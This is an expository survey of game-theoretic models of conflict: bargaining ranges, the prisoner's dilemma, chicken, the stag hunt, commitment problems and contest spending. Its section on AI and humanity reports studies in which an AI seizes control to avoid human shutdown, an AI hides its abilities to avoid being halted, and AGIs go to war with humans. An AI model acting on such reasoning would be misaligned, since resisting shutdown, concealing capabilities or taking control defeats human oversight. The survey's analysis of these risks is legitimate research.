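# Whether differing objectives produce lasting conflict between groups: models of bargaining, social dilemmas and coalitions

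## What differing objectives, conflict and separation mean

People, firms and states often have different objectives, and so do the computer programs that act on their behalf. Sometimes they trade, and sometimes they fight or stop dealing with each other. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have tried to predict which of these will happen, and when a conflict or a division into groups will last. Most of their models come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In these models, anything that makes such choices is called an agent.

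Agents whose wishes are further apart do not always fight more. A baker and a customer trade because the baker would rather have the money and the customer would rather have the bread. Two heirs with exactly the same taste in furniture may end up in court. Two armies that would both rather have stayed at home can still go to war if each expects the other to attack. To predict whether two parties will fight, an observer needs to know how compatible their wishes are and what each party can do about them, not just that they want different things.

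### Differing and opposed objectives

An agent's objective is what it is trying to bring about. In a model, a utility function represents the objective by giving every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, built such numbers from a few assumptions about consistent preferences, including preferences between gambles. Multiplying all of one agent's utilities by ten, or adding three to each, does not change the preferences they describe, so a 9 for one agent and a 9 for another need not mean equal satisfaction.

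Objectives differ when two agents rank outcomes differently, and are opposed to the extent that one agent's gain is the other's loss. Suppose A and B have a field and a boat to divide, and can share each in any proportion. A values the field at 9 and the boat at 1, while B values the field at 1 and the boat at 9. Splitting both equally gives each agent 5, but if A takes the field and B takes the boat, each gets 9.

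If B instead has the same tastes as A, both value the field at 9 and the boat at 1, and their utilities add up to 10 however they divide the goods. Half of everything still gives each of them 5, but no other division makes both better off. Raising A to 6, for example, lowers B to 4. A and B's interests in these scarce goods are therefore more opposed when their tastes are identical than when they differ.

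Groups with identical tastes can have different objectives. If A and B both want the field, A wants A to have it and B wants B to have it, so they rank the possible divisions in reverse order. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between two rivals for one prize and two teammates who win it together or not at all. Only the teammates share an objective. They say that in the vast majority of real interactions, objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed.

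*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) scores a population's misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen members hold incompatible goals. If a large population is evenly divided among mutually exclusive goals, the score is about one half for two goals and about three quarters for four. The measure treats every goal as compatible with itself, so if an analyst records "get the field" as the goal of both A and B, the pair scores zero, which means perfect alignment. If the analyst instead records "A gets the field" and "B gets the field", the same pair is in complete conflict. To get a meaningful score, the analyst has to specify who gets what.

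*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) shows in a simulation that rivals with identical tastes can turn on each other. Two learning programs shared a small grid world, where each earned one point per apple. Either could fire a beam at the other, and two hits removed the target from the game for a while. Hits earned no points. Programs became highly aggressive when they trained where apples grew back slowly or where a hit kept the rival away for long, and much less so when they trained where apples were plentiful. The programs could not communicate or make promises, so the result shows where rivalry comes from but not whether a deal could have prevented it.

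### Conflict, separation and persistence

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Conflict is a costly struggle that leaves every party worse off than some agreement they could have reached. "Worse off" is judged by what each party could expect before the struggle, since the winner may be happy with the outcome.

Conflict is puzzling because fighting destroys some of what the two sides want. Take A and B with identical tastes again, and suppose that a fight would ruin a fifth of the goods and give the rest to either side with equal chance. Each then expects 4 from fighting. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 4. There are many such divisions, but A and B disagree completely about which one to choose. The economist Thomas Schelling built his theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on this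 mixture of shared and opposed interests. He treated completely opposed interests as a special case, rare outside wars of extermination, and held that "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations".

Other writers define conflict more broadly. Hammond and colleagues count any outcome among agents with partly shared interests as conflict if a Pareto improvement was possible. This includes a fishery that its users have emptied without any hostile act. In the narrower sense, the empty fishery is a failure to cooperate but not a conflict, so evidence about overfishing may not apply to arguments about war.

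Separation is a stable division into groups that deal mainly with their own members. Conflict and separation can each occur without the other. A strike is conflict without separation, because workers and employer hurt each other for some weeks and then go back to working together. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey of the work behind that year's economics prize, describes Schelling's model of neighbourhoods, which is an example of separation without conflict. In the model, residents who mildly prefer not to be in a local minority, and do not want to dominate anyone, can sort themselves into segregated districts after a small disturbance.

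Conflict or separation is persistent when it continues after the event that started it has passed. Beliefs, habits or self-interest can keep it going. Self-interest does so when the parties are in a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its choice alone. In symbols, if s\* is the set of choices and u_i is agent i's utility, then u_i(s_i\*, s_-i\*) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_-i\*) for every agent i and every alternative s_i, where s_-i\* stands for everyone else's choices. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Two neighbours who each pay for guards because the other does may be in equilibrium, even though both would be richer if neither did. Equilibria can also persist without a quarrel, as when one country drives on the left and another on the right.

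### What a deal would be

Bargaining theory starts from the disagreement point, which is the pair of utilities, d_A and d_B, that parties A and B get if they reach no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over this point, (u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B), where u_A and u_B are their utilities from the agreement. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: no other available outcome is better for both parties; parties in mirror-image positions gain equally; removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome; and neither does rescaling one party's utilities, since utilities have no natural unit.

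His example has two people, Bill and Jack, with nine goods between them and no money. Jack owns a pen worth 10 to Bill and 1 to himself. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for the pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but these numbers can't be compared to see who benefited more, because each person's gain is measured on a separate scale.

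In the field and boat example, suppose A can secure 4 without B's agreement, while B can secure nothing without A's. If both prefer the field, the solution maximizes (u_A − 4)(10 − u_A), which gives A 7 and B 3, where equal fallbacks would have given them 5 each. If their tastes differ as in the first case, A still takes the field and B the boat, for 9 each, as with equal fallbacks. With these numbers, A's stronger fallback gains it 2 when tastes coincide and nothing when they differ. Parties who want the same thing therefore have a reason to invest in threats that parties with different tastes lack.

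Nash assumed highly rational bargainers of equal skill who fully know each other's preferences. Under those assumptions they always reach a deal, so his solution predicts which deal but cannot explain a breakdown. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes one way bargaining can break down even between parties with good intentions. In one of its games, two players get nothing unless they pick the same option. One option pays them 4 and 1, and the other pays them 2 each. A player who wants the largest total chooses the first option, and a player who wants the best result for the worse-off player chooses the second. Nash's product favours a shared coin toss between the two options. If two companies separately train negotiating programs, each using a different one of these defensible rules, both may end up with nothing.

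### Three games

Much of the literature on conflict uses three small games. In each, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect (not cooperate). The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second player's. The figures for chicken and the stag hunt come from Leibo and colleagues.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
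| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 5 | 1, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5, 0 | 4, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, with 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1, though both could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is also the only outcome that both players would want to leave together. The dilemma can arise without hostile or even clashing tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of a pair who each own a cap in the colour the other prefers. The field and boat example has the same structure when A starts with the boat but prefers the field, B starts with the field but prefers the boat, and each decides separately whether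 to hand over what it has. If both do, each gets 9, and if neither does, each keeps 1. An agent that receives and gives nothing back ends up with 10 and leaves the other with 0. This pair has the most to gain from trade, but without some way to make the exchange binding, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Defecting, which here means driving straight on, is best only if the other player yields. If both defect, they collide. The game has two equilibria in which one player yields and the other does not, and each player prefers the one in which the other yields. In the remaining equilibrium, neither can tell who will yield, and each defects at random. With the payoffs in the table, each defects half the time, so they collide in one round out of four. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences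 uses the example of two countries that may mobilize over a patch of territory, and concludes that, for plausible payoffs, a better deal for the loser makes war less likely. In the table, raising the yielding player's payoff from 1 to 2 cuts the chance that each player defects to one third and the chance of a collision to one ninth.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can hunt hares alone. Both prefer the joint hunt, and it is an equilibrium because neither gains by leaving if the other stays. But a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. If a hare is worth half a hunter's share of the stag, each should join only if the other is more likely than not to turn up. Doubt about the other is enough to send both after hares, which is also an equilibrium. Schelling applied the same reasoning to surprise attack, using the example of an armed householder who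 meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Leibo and colleagues name two reasons for defecting, greed and fear. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one, and fear means that being exploited is worse than mutual defection. Chicken has only greed, the stag hunt has only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma has both. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies the same distinction to players with unequal payoffs.

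Payoffs depend on circumstances as well as on what the parties want, so a change in circumstances can turn one game into another. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated economy in which profit-seeking companies could spend money on limiting climate damage. At the original settings there was almost no dilemma, because self-interested programs did about as well in total as any arrangement could. When the researchers made each unit of spending 70 times as effective against climate risk, a dilemma appeared, because the companies still sought profit but could now do better in total by cooperating than by each following its own interest.

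### Four views and where they part

In the bargaining view, fighting is wasteful, so both sides usually prefer a range of agreements to it, and differing objectives alone don't explain why they fight. In the contest view, the objectives themselves cause conflict, and both sides put more into the struggle the more the prize is worth and the more one side's gain is the other's loss. In the social dilemma view, incentives and enforcement, including the prospect of meeting again, determine whether agents with almost any objectives cooperate or defect. In the coalition and sorting view, agents choose whom to deal with and settle into lasting groups when no set of them could do better by breaking away.

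These views can all be right about some cases, but they differ on what to expect in general, including whether parties reach the deals open to them. People who hold the bargaining view expect them to, unless there is a specific obstacle, such as one side being unable to prove its strength or to make a promise the other would trust. People who hold the contest view expect a good deal of waste even in ordinary cases.

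Another disagreement is over what divides groups. If agents sort by what they want, a change in objectives should change who groups with whom. But people also sort by labels, visible marks of membership such as an accent or a team shirt. These need not be related to objectives, so a division based on labels could persist among people who want the same things.

The last question is whether conflict continues once it has begun. If a fight starts because each side misjudges the other's strength, fighting should correct the mistake and bring a settlement nearer. If the conflict is an equilibrium, like mutual defection, it can last as long as the incentives stay the same.

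## The view that differing objectives leave room for a deal

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that an explanation of a war must identify what stopped the two sides from settling. Fighting is wasteful, so some settlement should have suited both sides better. Historians often explain a war by showing that both governments wanted it because each thought the likely gains outweighed the losses, but Fearon objected that this leaves the failure to settle unexplained. He asked only why two rational states, each acting as a single agent, would ever fight. He set aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear the losses, although he thought the latter very important in practice.

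### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and fighting costs each of them 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any share above 50 to war, and B prefers war to any division that gives A more than 70. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both prefer to war, which here give A between 50 and 70. If the whole prize counts as 1, p is A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs, A's share in this range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. The width of the range is c_A + c_B, the total cost the two sides avoid by not fighting.

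A and B have directly opposed objectives, since every unit A gains is one B loses, yet there is still room for a deal. An imbalance of power doesn't remove it either. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves up to between 80 and 100, so B gets a worse deal, but still no worse than war would give it. A more valuable prize leaves the bargainers less room for error relative to what is at stake. With a prize of 200 and the same costs, the range runs from 110 to 130, which is a tenth of the prize instead of a fifth.

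Fearon's proof requires both sides to accept that there is some true probability that A would win, even if they estimate it differently. It also requires a prize they can divide finely, and leaders who would take half for certain over an even chance of all or nothing. He thought few leaders had ever preferred the gamble, with Hitler as a possible exception.

A and B still have to settle on one deal within the range, and they could in principle haggle forever. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that well-informed bargainers need not do so. In his model, two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each round of delay makes it worth less to them. Let δ_A and δ_B be the fractions of its value that survive one round, so that a more patient bargainer has a δ closer to 1. If A proposes first, A need only offer B as much as B could get by refusing and making the next proposal. In that next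 proposal, B would need to offer A only what A could get by waiting another round. Only one pair of proposals fits both conditions, and it gives the first proposer a share of (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_Aδ_B). If both have a δ of 0.9, A gets about 53%. If B's δ is only 0.8, A gets about 71%. A more patient bargainer gets a larger share, but there is no delay, because B accepts the first offer. According to Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, economists expected to explain delay by adding private information to this model, but this turned out to be much harder than they expected.

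### What one side knows and the other does not

Disagreement about who would win can remove the bargaining range. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and fighting would cost each side 10. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 but B thinks A's chance is only 0.3, A insists on 50 and B on 60, which together exceed the prize. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that wars usually begin this way. Fearon accepted the arithmetic but asked what caused the disagreement. Two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so one of them must know something that the other doesn't. Even then, each should treat the other's confidence as evidence, and both would gain from sharing what they know, so we still need to explain why they don't.

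The same puzzle arises when the two sides agree about strength but not about costs. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6, but A doesn't know whether war would cost B 5 or 30. A makes a single offer, and if B refuses, they fight. If B's cost is 5, it can expect 35 from war and will accept no less. If its cost is 30, it will accept 10. A can offer 35 and keep 65 for certain, or offer 10 and get 90 if B's cost is high and a war worth 50 if it is low. If q is the chance that B's cost is high, the low offer is worth 90q + 50(1 − q) to A, which exceeds 65 when q is above 0.375. At q = 0.5, A makes the low offer, and half the time the result is war. Both sides would have done better with a 60–40 split than with war, whatever B's cost, but the low offer gives A more on average.

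A would learn nothing if B simply announced its costs, because a B whose cost is 30 gains 25 by passing for one whose cost is 5, and so would make the same announcement. Fearon proves more generally that if talking costs nothing, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, leaving aside equilibria in which A picks its demands at random. To be believed, B has to do something it would not dare to do if its costs were high, such as mobilizing troops or staking its leaders' reputation in public. Such steps can themselves bring war closer.

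In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not stand by if Austria attacked Serbia. The warnings were sincere, but they had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia would say the same thing if it were bluffing. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because Russia had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

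Hidden information also prevents some beneficial deals where neither side is threatening the other. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation and can't be sure which is higher, no bargaining procedure ensures that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more. The theorem assumes that either may walk away, that each will misstate their valuation when that helps them, and that no outsider subsidizes the deal. In the standard example, each valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two made every worthwhile trade, their average combined gain would be 1/6. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the buyer's valuation is higher by at least 1/4, and their average combined gain is 9/64, about 84% of the maximum. They miss more than four in ten of the worthwhile trades, but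 these are the ones with the least to gain. Fearon takes the theorem to suggest that hidden information does the most harm when the bargaining range is already narrow.

### Promises that would not hold

A deal can fail even when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. The winner of a war this year would take both amounts, and A would win with probability 0.8. By next year, A's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.2. A war in either year costs each side 10. War now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to A. If A keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this year. It can get at most 30 next year, because B could then expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war and would accept no less. A attacks this year because peace is worth at most 130 to it, which is less than the 150 it expects from war.

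Both would do better than in a war now if B could promise A 80 in each year. A would get 160 instead of 150, and B would get 40 instead of 30. But next year the promise would leave B with 20 when it could get 70 by fighting, and A can see this in advance. A attacks now to avoid the peace it would have to accept once B is stronger. As Fearon points out, A need not fear that B will attack it later. Neither side has to misjudge the other's intentions or be unusually greedy.

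Powell found one condition behind this case and several others, including coups and long civil wars. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides save by keeping the peace. In the example, B can secure 30 now and 70 next year, a rise of 40, while peace saves only the 20 that the two sides would lose in a war. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, B could secure 40 next year, a rise of 10, and could honor a deal worth as much as 160 to A. A large shift in power is therefore less dangerous if it happens slowly or if war would cause very large losses.

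An advantage from striking first creates a similar difficulty. Suppose again that the prize is 100, and that A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. A will now accept peace only if it gets at least 65, and B only if A gets at most 55. No division satisfies both, although both would prefer a 60–40 split to a war in which neither surprises the other. Fearon doubted that this had often caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought such an advantage usually narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes other obstacles harder to overcome.

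The disputed object can also be a source of power. Powell's examples are the Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia in 1938, where any concession would have strengthened the other side for its next demand. A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving away some of its new strength. In the old European practice of "compensation", a state that had gained territory let its rivals gain some too, which Fearon interprets as a way to avoid an attack.

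Powell argues that commitment problems explain some wars better than hidden information does. Before going to war in 1939, Britain learned more about Hitler, above all when Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and became surer that it faced an adversary it would rather fight than satisfy. If Britain had gone to war because it was unsure what would satisfy him, learning more should have helped the two sides settle. Powell also notes that the simple model leaves out the burden of keeping the peace. Two states that must stay armed forever to deter each other may lose less by fighting one war to remove the threat.

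Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to divide. If A must have all of the prize or none of it, neither outcome falls between 50 and 70. Fearon accepted that this could cause a war but doubted that it often did, since states can pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Before the Franco-Prussian war of 1870, which began with a dispute over the Spanish throne, probably nobody considered having the two candidates reign in alternate years. Custom and domestic politics ruled that out, and Fearon thought they also explain why most other prizes seem indivisible.

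Powell argues that an agreement both sides prefer to war exists even for a prize that nobody can split. If A and B draw lots for the whole prize, with a 0.6 chance for A, the draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while a war with the same odds is worth 50 and 30. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing and could still expect 30 from a war, so the draw works only if something binds the loser, as a contract binds the parties to an arbitration. Powell concludes that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem, and that rational states fight only because of hidden information or promises that they can't make binding.

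### Incompatible demands

Powell gives little weight to coordination failures, in which the parties could have settled on a peaceful equilibrium but end up in a violent one. This view seems right for a stag hunt, where both parties want the same outcome and can tell each other so. It is less convincing when each wants a different peaceful outcome, as in chicken.

Suppose A and B know everything about each other's strength and costs, and each makes a binding announcement, at the same moment, of the least it will accept. A can demand 55 or 65, and B can demand 35 or 45. If the demands add up to more than 100 they fight, and otherwise each gets what it asked for. The lower demand guarantees A 55. The higher demand gives A 65 if B demands 35 and a war worth 50 if B demands 45, so it is the better choice if A thinks the chance that B will demand 35 is more than one third. The same threshold applies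 to B. If each thinks the other equally likely to make either demand, both demand the higher amount, and their ability to make binding commitments leads them to fight.

### Whether more capable agents would avoid these failures

Recent work applies this theory to advanced AI, partly because software may be able to prove and promise things that governments cannot. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton presents a taxonomy, developed with Martin and DiGiovanni, of the causes of conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. The main causes are private information that agents can't or won't disclose, the inability to commit to a settlement, and miscoordination, of which incompatible commitments are the most serious kind. Clifton believes the full list covers every way rational agents could end up with one outcome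 when they would all have preferred another, apart from a few implausible cases.

AI systems might disclose information by letting each other inspect copies of themselves. Sometimes it is enough that proof is possible. If B could prove that its cost of war was 5, it would lose nothing by doing so, so A could take silence as a sign that the cost was 30. Proof is more of a problem when it also reveals something else, such as the design of a secret weapon. For these cases, Clifton suggests conditional disclosure. The copies could examine each other and report only what the bargain needs, or one side could reveal its secret on condition that the other had already bound itself not to exploit it. Two systems might also make a treaty binding by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

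*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces conditional commitment to Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining and to Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 idea that players could submit computer programs that read each other before acting. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and otherwise defects. If both submit it, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

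Kalai and colleagues generalized the result in 2010. If players can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can draw lots together, they can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible result that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents. Results of this kind are called folk theorems. This one means that inability to commit need not stop well-informed agents from reaching an efficient outcome, but it doesn't determine which outcome they will reach. In chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, a player can guarantee itself only 1, so payoffs of 4 and 1, 3 and 3, and 1 and 4 all qualify, and each player may commit to holding out for the result it likes best.

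Clifton therefore expects disclosure and commitment to remove some causes of conflict but not incompatible commitments, since agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Agents may even race to commit first so that others have to adapt. Hammond and colleagues add that an AI agent's commitment is credible only to the extent that its owner can't intervene, which gives owners a reason to hand over more control. Making threats somewhat more credible could also make matters worse, because agents may make more of them and then have to carry some out. Early AGIs might also be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors.

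In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy they called a safe Pareto improvement. This is an agreement that leaves no player worse off, and can leave some better off, however they would have played without it. The players don't need to agree on what would otherwise have happened. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with a version of chicken. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

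| | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never do this unprompted, because swerving always gives a higher payoff. Under the agreement, both players write "dare" or "swerve" and then do what the agreement prescribes for that combination. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots, and collide with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise.

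The softer collision doesn't tempt either player to dare more often, because swerving has become more attractive in proportion. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so neither player's preferences change. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each dares one time in six, with or without the agreement. The argument assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way. There must also be an outcome to improve on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that, without side payments, no agreement of this type exists in a two-player game if the players might already reach two different efficient results, as they might in ordinary chicken. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays according to what they write down, such agreements exist in almost any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss.

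*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops a version of safe Pareto improvements for programs that can read each other's code. If two programs would otherwise reach a wasteful outcome, a "renegotiation" step moves them to one that is better for each. A related proposal, which Clifton discusses, is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, so that it responds to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as it would to a threat against what its overseer values. If someone makes the harmless threat and carries it out, little harm follows.

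### AI and humanity

In April 2024, in an online discussion of Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Matthew Barnett used the bargaining view to argue that AI systems would probably compromise with humans. Economists routinely model strangers, firms and countries as sharing no goals, and these models rarely predict war as the normal result. Barnett saw no reason why the models should fail when one party is an AI. Another participant replied that the simplest model predicts peace but that small changes to it predict war. If an AI faction is 99% sure of winning and humans think their own chances are even, no deal will look better than war to both sides unless war would destroy about half of what is at stake. Humans would also need some assurance that a stronger AI wouldn't dispossess them later.

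In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) develops these doubts into a systematic argument. He considers AGIs that have goals conflicting with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He thinks bargaining models would be a poor fit if one side were overwhelmingly stronger, as they are for people who step on anthills.

Goldstein's first reason for expecting war is lack of information. Test scores are a poor guide to who would win a conflict, nobody has fought such a war before, and engineers can't work out an AI system's plans by examining its workings. He recognises that this makes the outcome hard to predict but doesn't necessarily make the two sides disagree about it. He adds that the two sides may analyse evidence differently, that people may be too sure of their own control, and that both sides have reason to bluff. Barnett had asked why peace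 should become less likely than it is among humans if one side became more rational. The other participant answered that human governments have a long record of wars against each other to learn from.

Goldstein has a stronger argument from shifts in power, which holds even if nobody misjudges anything. AI systems improve as developers spend more on training them, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may come to improve themselves. Humans are then in A's position in the two-year example and have a reason to act before the balance changes. Some of the likely disputes are also about power itself. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI and winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it, so a compromise on either point changes the terms of the next bargain. By Powell's condition, the danger depends on how fast power shifts compared with how much a war would destroy, so Goldstein's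 case is strongest for sudden jumps.

Goldstein's remaining reason concerns how far a war would spread. Armies have often spared cities or stopped at rivers because each side expected the other to do the same. In his example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint therefore makes sense for a side only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will show it too. Such limits usually depend on some similarity between the enemies, and AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return. He proposes better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast they grow, property rights that would make trade possible, and a territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica.

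Readers of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* raised other objections. One doubted that there would be a single human side and a single AI side. Goldstein answered that his argument only requires one AI, or several acting together, to become strong enough to compete with states. Another reader thought that a disaster caused by AI might be more like an earthquake than a rival, with nobody to negotiate with. This objection challenges the bargaining view's assumption that someone on the other side can accept an offer.

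*Freeing Thucydides*, an online essay, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same theory. States can't bind themselves because no higher authority enforces their agreements. An AI system that reliably followed fixed rules, and that rival powers trusted with weapons, could enforce them. It could also check secrets without passing them on. The essay concedes that each means of verification itself needs verifying, and that faster change makes commitment problems worse. It tentatively suggests that partial verification would be enough, given how much the parties would lose by fighting. A reader replied that, as the stakes rise, the parties may be unable to bear the uncertainty and may fight before any such arrangement exists. Whether AI removes more commitment problems than it creates therefore depends a good deal on whether such an enforcer arrives before a sudden shift in power.

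*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) leaves out bargaining and so reaches a more pessimistic result. It models an AI that earns a reward r each period and values each period at 99% of the one before. Humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down each period unless it seizes control, which always succeeds. Continuing to cooperate is worth about 50r, and seizing control is worth 99r minus a one-time cost, so the AI seizes control unless that cost exceeds about 49r. But if humans could credibly promise never to shut it down, cooperation would be worth 100r, and the AI would have no reason to fight even if seizing control cost nothing. Conflict arises in this model because humans have made no such promise, and they may have good reasons not to.

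A peaceful bargain may still leave humans worse off than they were before AI. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks when it would not. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, and a strong AI could push this below what humans used to have. An AI that doesn't care about humans, loses nothing in a conflict with them, and could produce 90% as much without their help would give up at most 10% of all resources to keep that help. How much humans need depends on how productive AI makes the resources they hold. If it makes them five times as productive, humans need a fifth of all resources to regain their old standard of living in Mohseni's model. Trade alone can then keep them above that standard only while the AI could produce less than 80% as much without them. This limit is higher if humans can harm the AI, but a given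 amount of damage matters less to an AI that produces more.

In Mohseni's model, the two classic obstacles to a deal, commitment problems and private information, can also combine. Humans who expect worse terms later have a reason to halt the development of more capable AI, even when a binding promise about those terms would leave both sides better off. If humans would halt any AI they found to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities, even if its goals aren't hostile. Mohseni concludes that people should try to obtain commitments while AI still depends on them. His claim that only near-perfect alignment would suffice in the long run assumes that an AI's goals can't be fully satisfied. He allows that growth could leave enough resources to provide for humans as well if those goals can be satisfied.

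### Spite and refusal to settle

The bargaining range exists because both sides dislike the costs of war, and spite weakens that dislike. Suppose that A and B, dividing their prize of 100, each subtract half of the other's payoff from their own. The range then shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. If each subtracts all of the other's payoff, only a split of exactly 60 to 40 is left, and both are indifferent between that and war because the damage to the enemy offsets their own losses.

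Clifton describes another exception, an unforgiving agent that would rather punish the other side forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferred settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one. *Freeing Thucydides* also accepts that agents who value harm to each other have nothing to gain from peace, but calls the case fairly contrived.

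Clifton agrees the extreme cases are unlikely, but thinks milder forms matter because they make the other obstacles worse. Training could produce them if developers keep whichever systems score highest relative to their opponents, because a system can then benefit by giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's. In the example, counting half of the other side's payoff as a loss narrows the range of acceptable deals to a third of its width, so a smaller misjudgement of the other side's strength is enough to prevent a deal.

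## The view that opposed objectives are themselves a cause of conflict

Bargaining models of war explain why two sides that already have armies would use them, whereas contest models start with the decision to build the armies. If two sides want incompatible things and nobody stops them from taking what they want, each has a reason to spend money on soldiers, lawyers or lobbyists. The more each would lose if the other got its way, the more it spends. Much of one side's spending only cancels out the other's, so in these models opposed objectives cause waste even when neither side misjudges anything.

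Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict as an interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against each other. Two litigants, for example, each pay a lawyer to counter the other's, whereas a carpenter and a bricklayer combine their work to build a house. By this definition, two neighbours who arm against each other are in conflict even if they have never fought. Skaperdas and Vaidya call a conflict pure if the effort brings no benefit to outsiders, which excludes sports contests because spectators enjoy them.

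### A contest over a prize

Suppose A and B each want all of a prize worth V. A spends x trying to win it and B spends y. In the simplest model, A wins with probability x/(x + y), its share of the total spending, and neither side gets its spending back. A's expected net gain is therefore Vx/(x + y) − x.

A small increase in A's spending raises its expected winnings by Vy/(x + y)² per unit spent. A keeps spending until this rate falls to 1, when an extra unit brings in only what it costs. B does the same, and since the two are in the same position, they spend the same amount. Setting y = x turns the condition into V/(4x) = 1, so each spends V/4. For a prize of 100, each spends 25. Together they waste half the value of the prize, because each has the same even chance of winning as if neither had spent anything.

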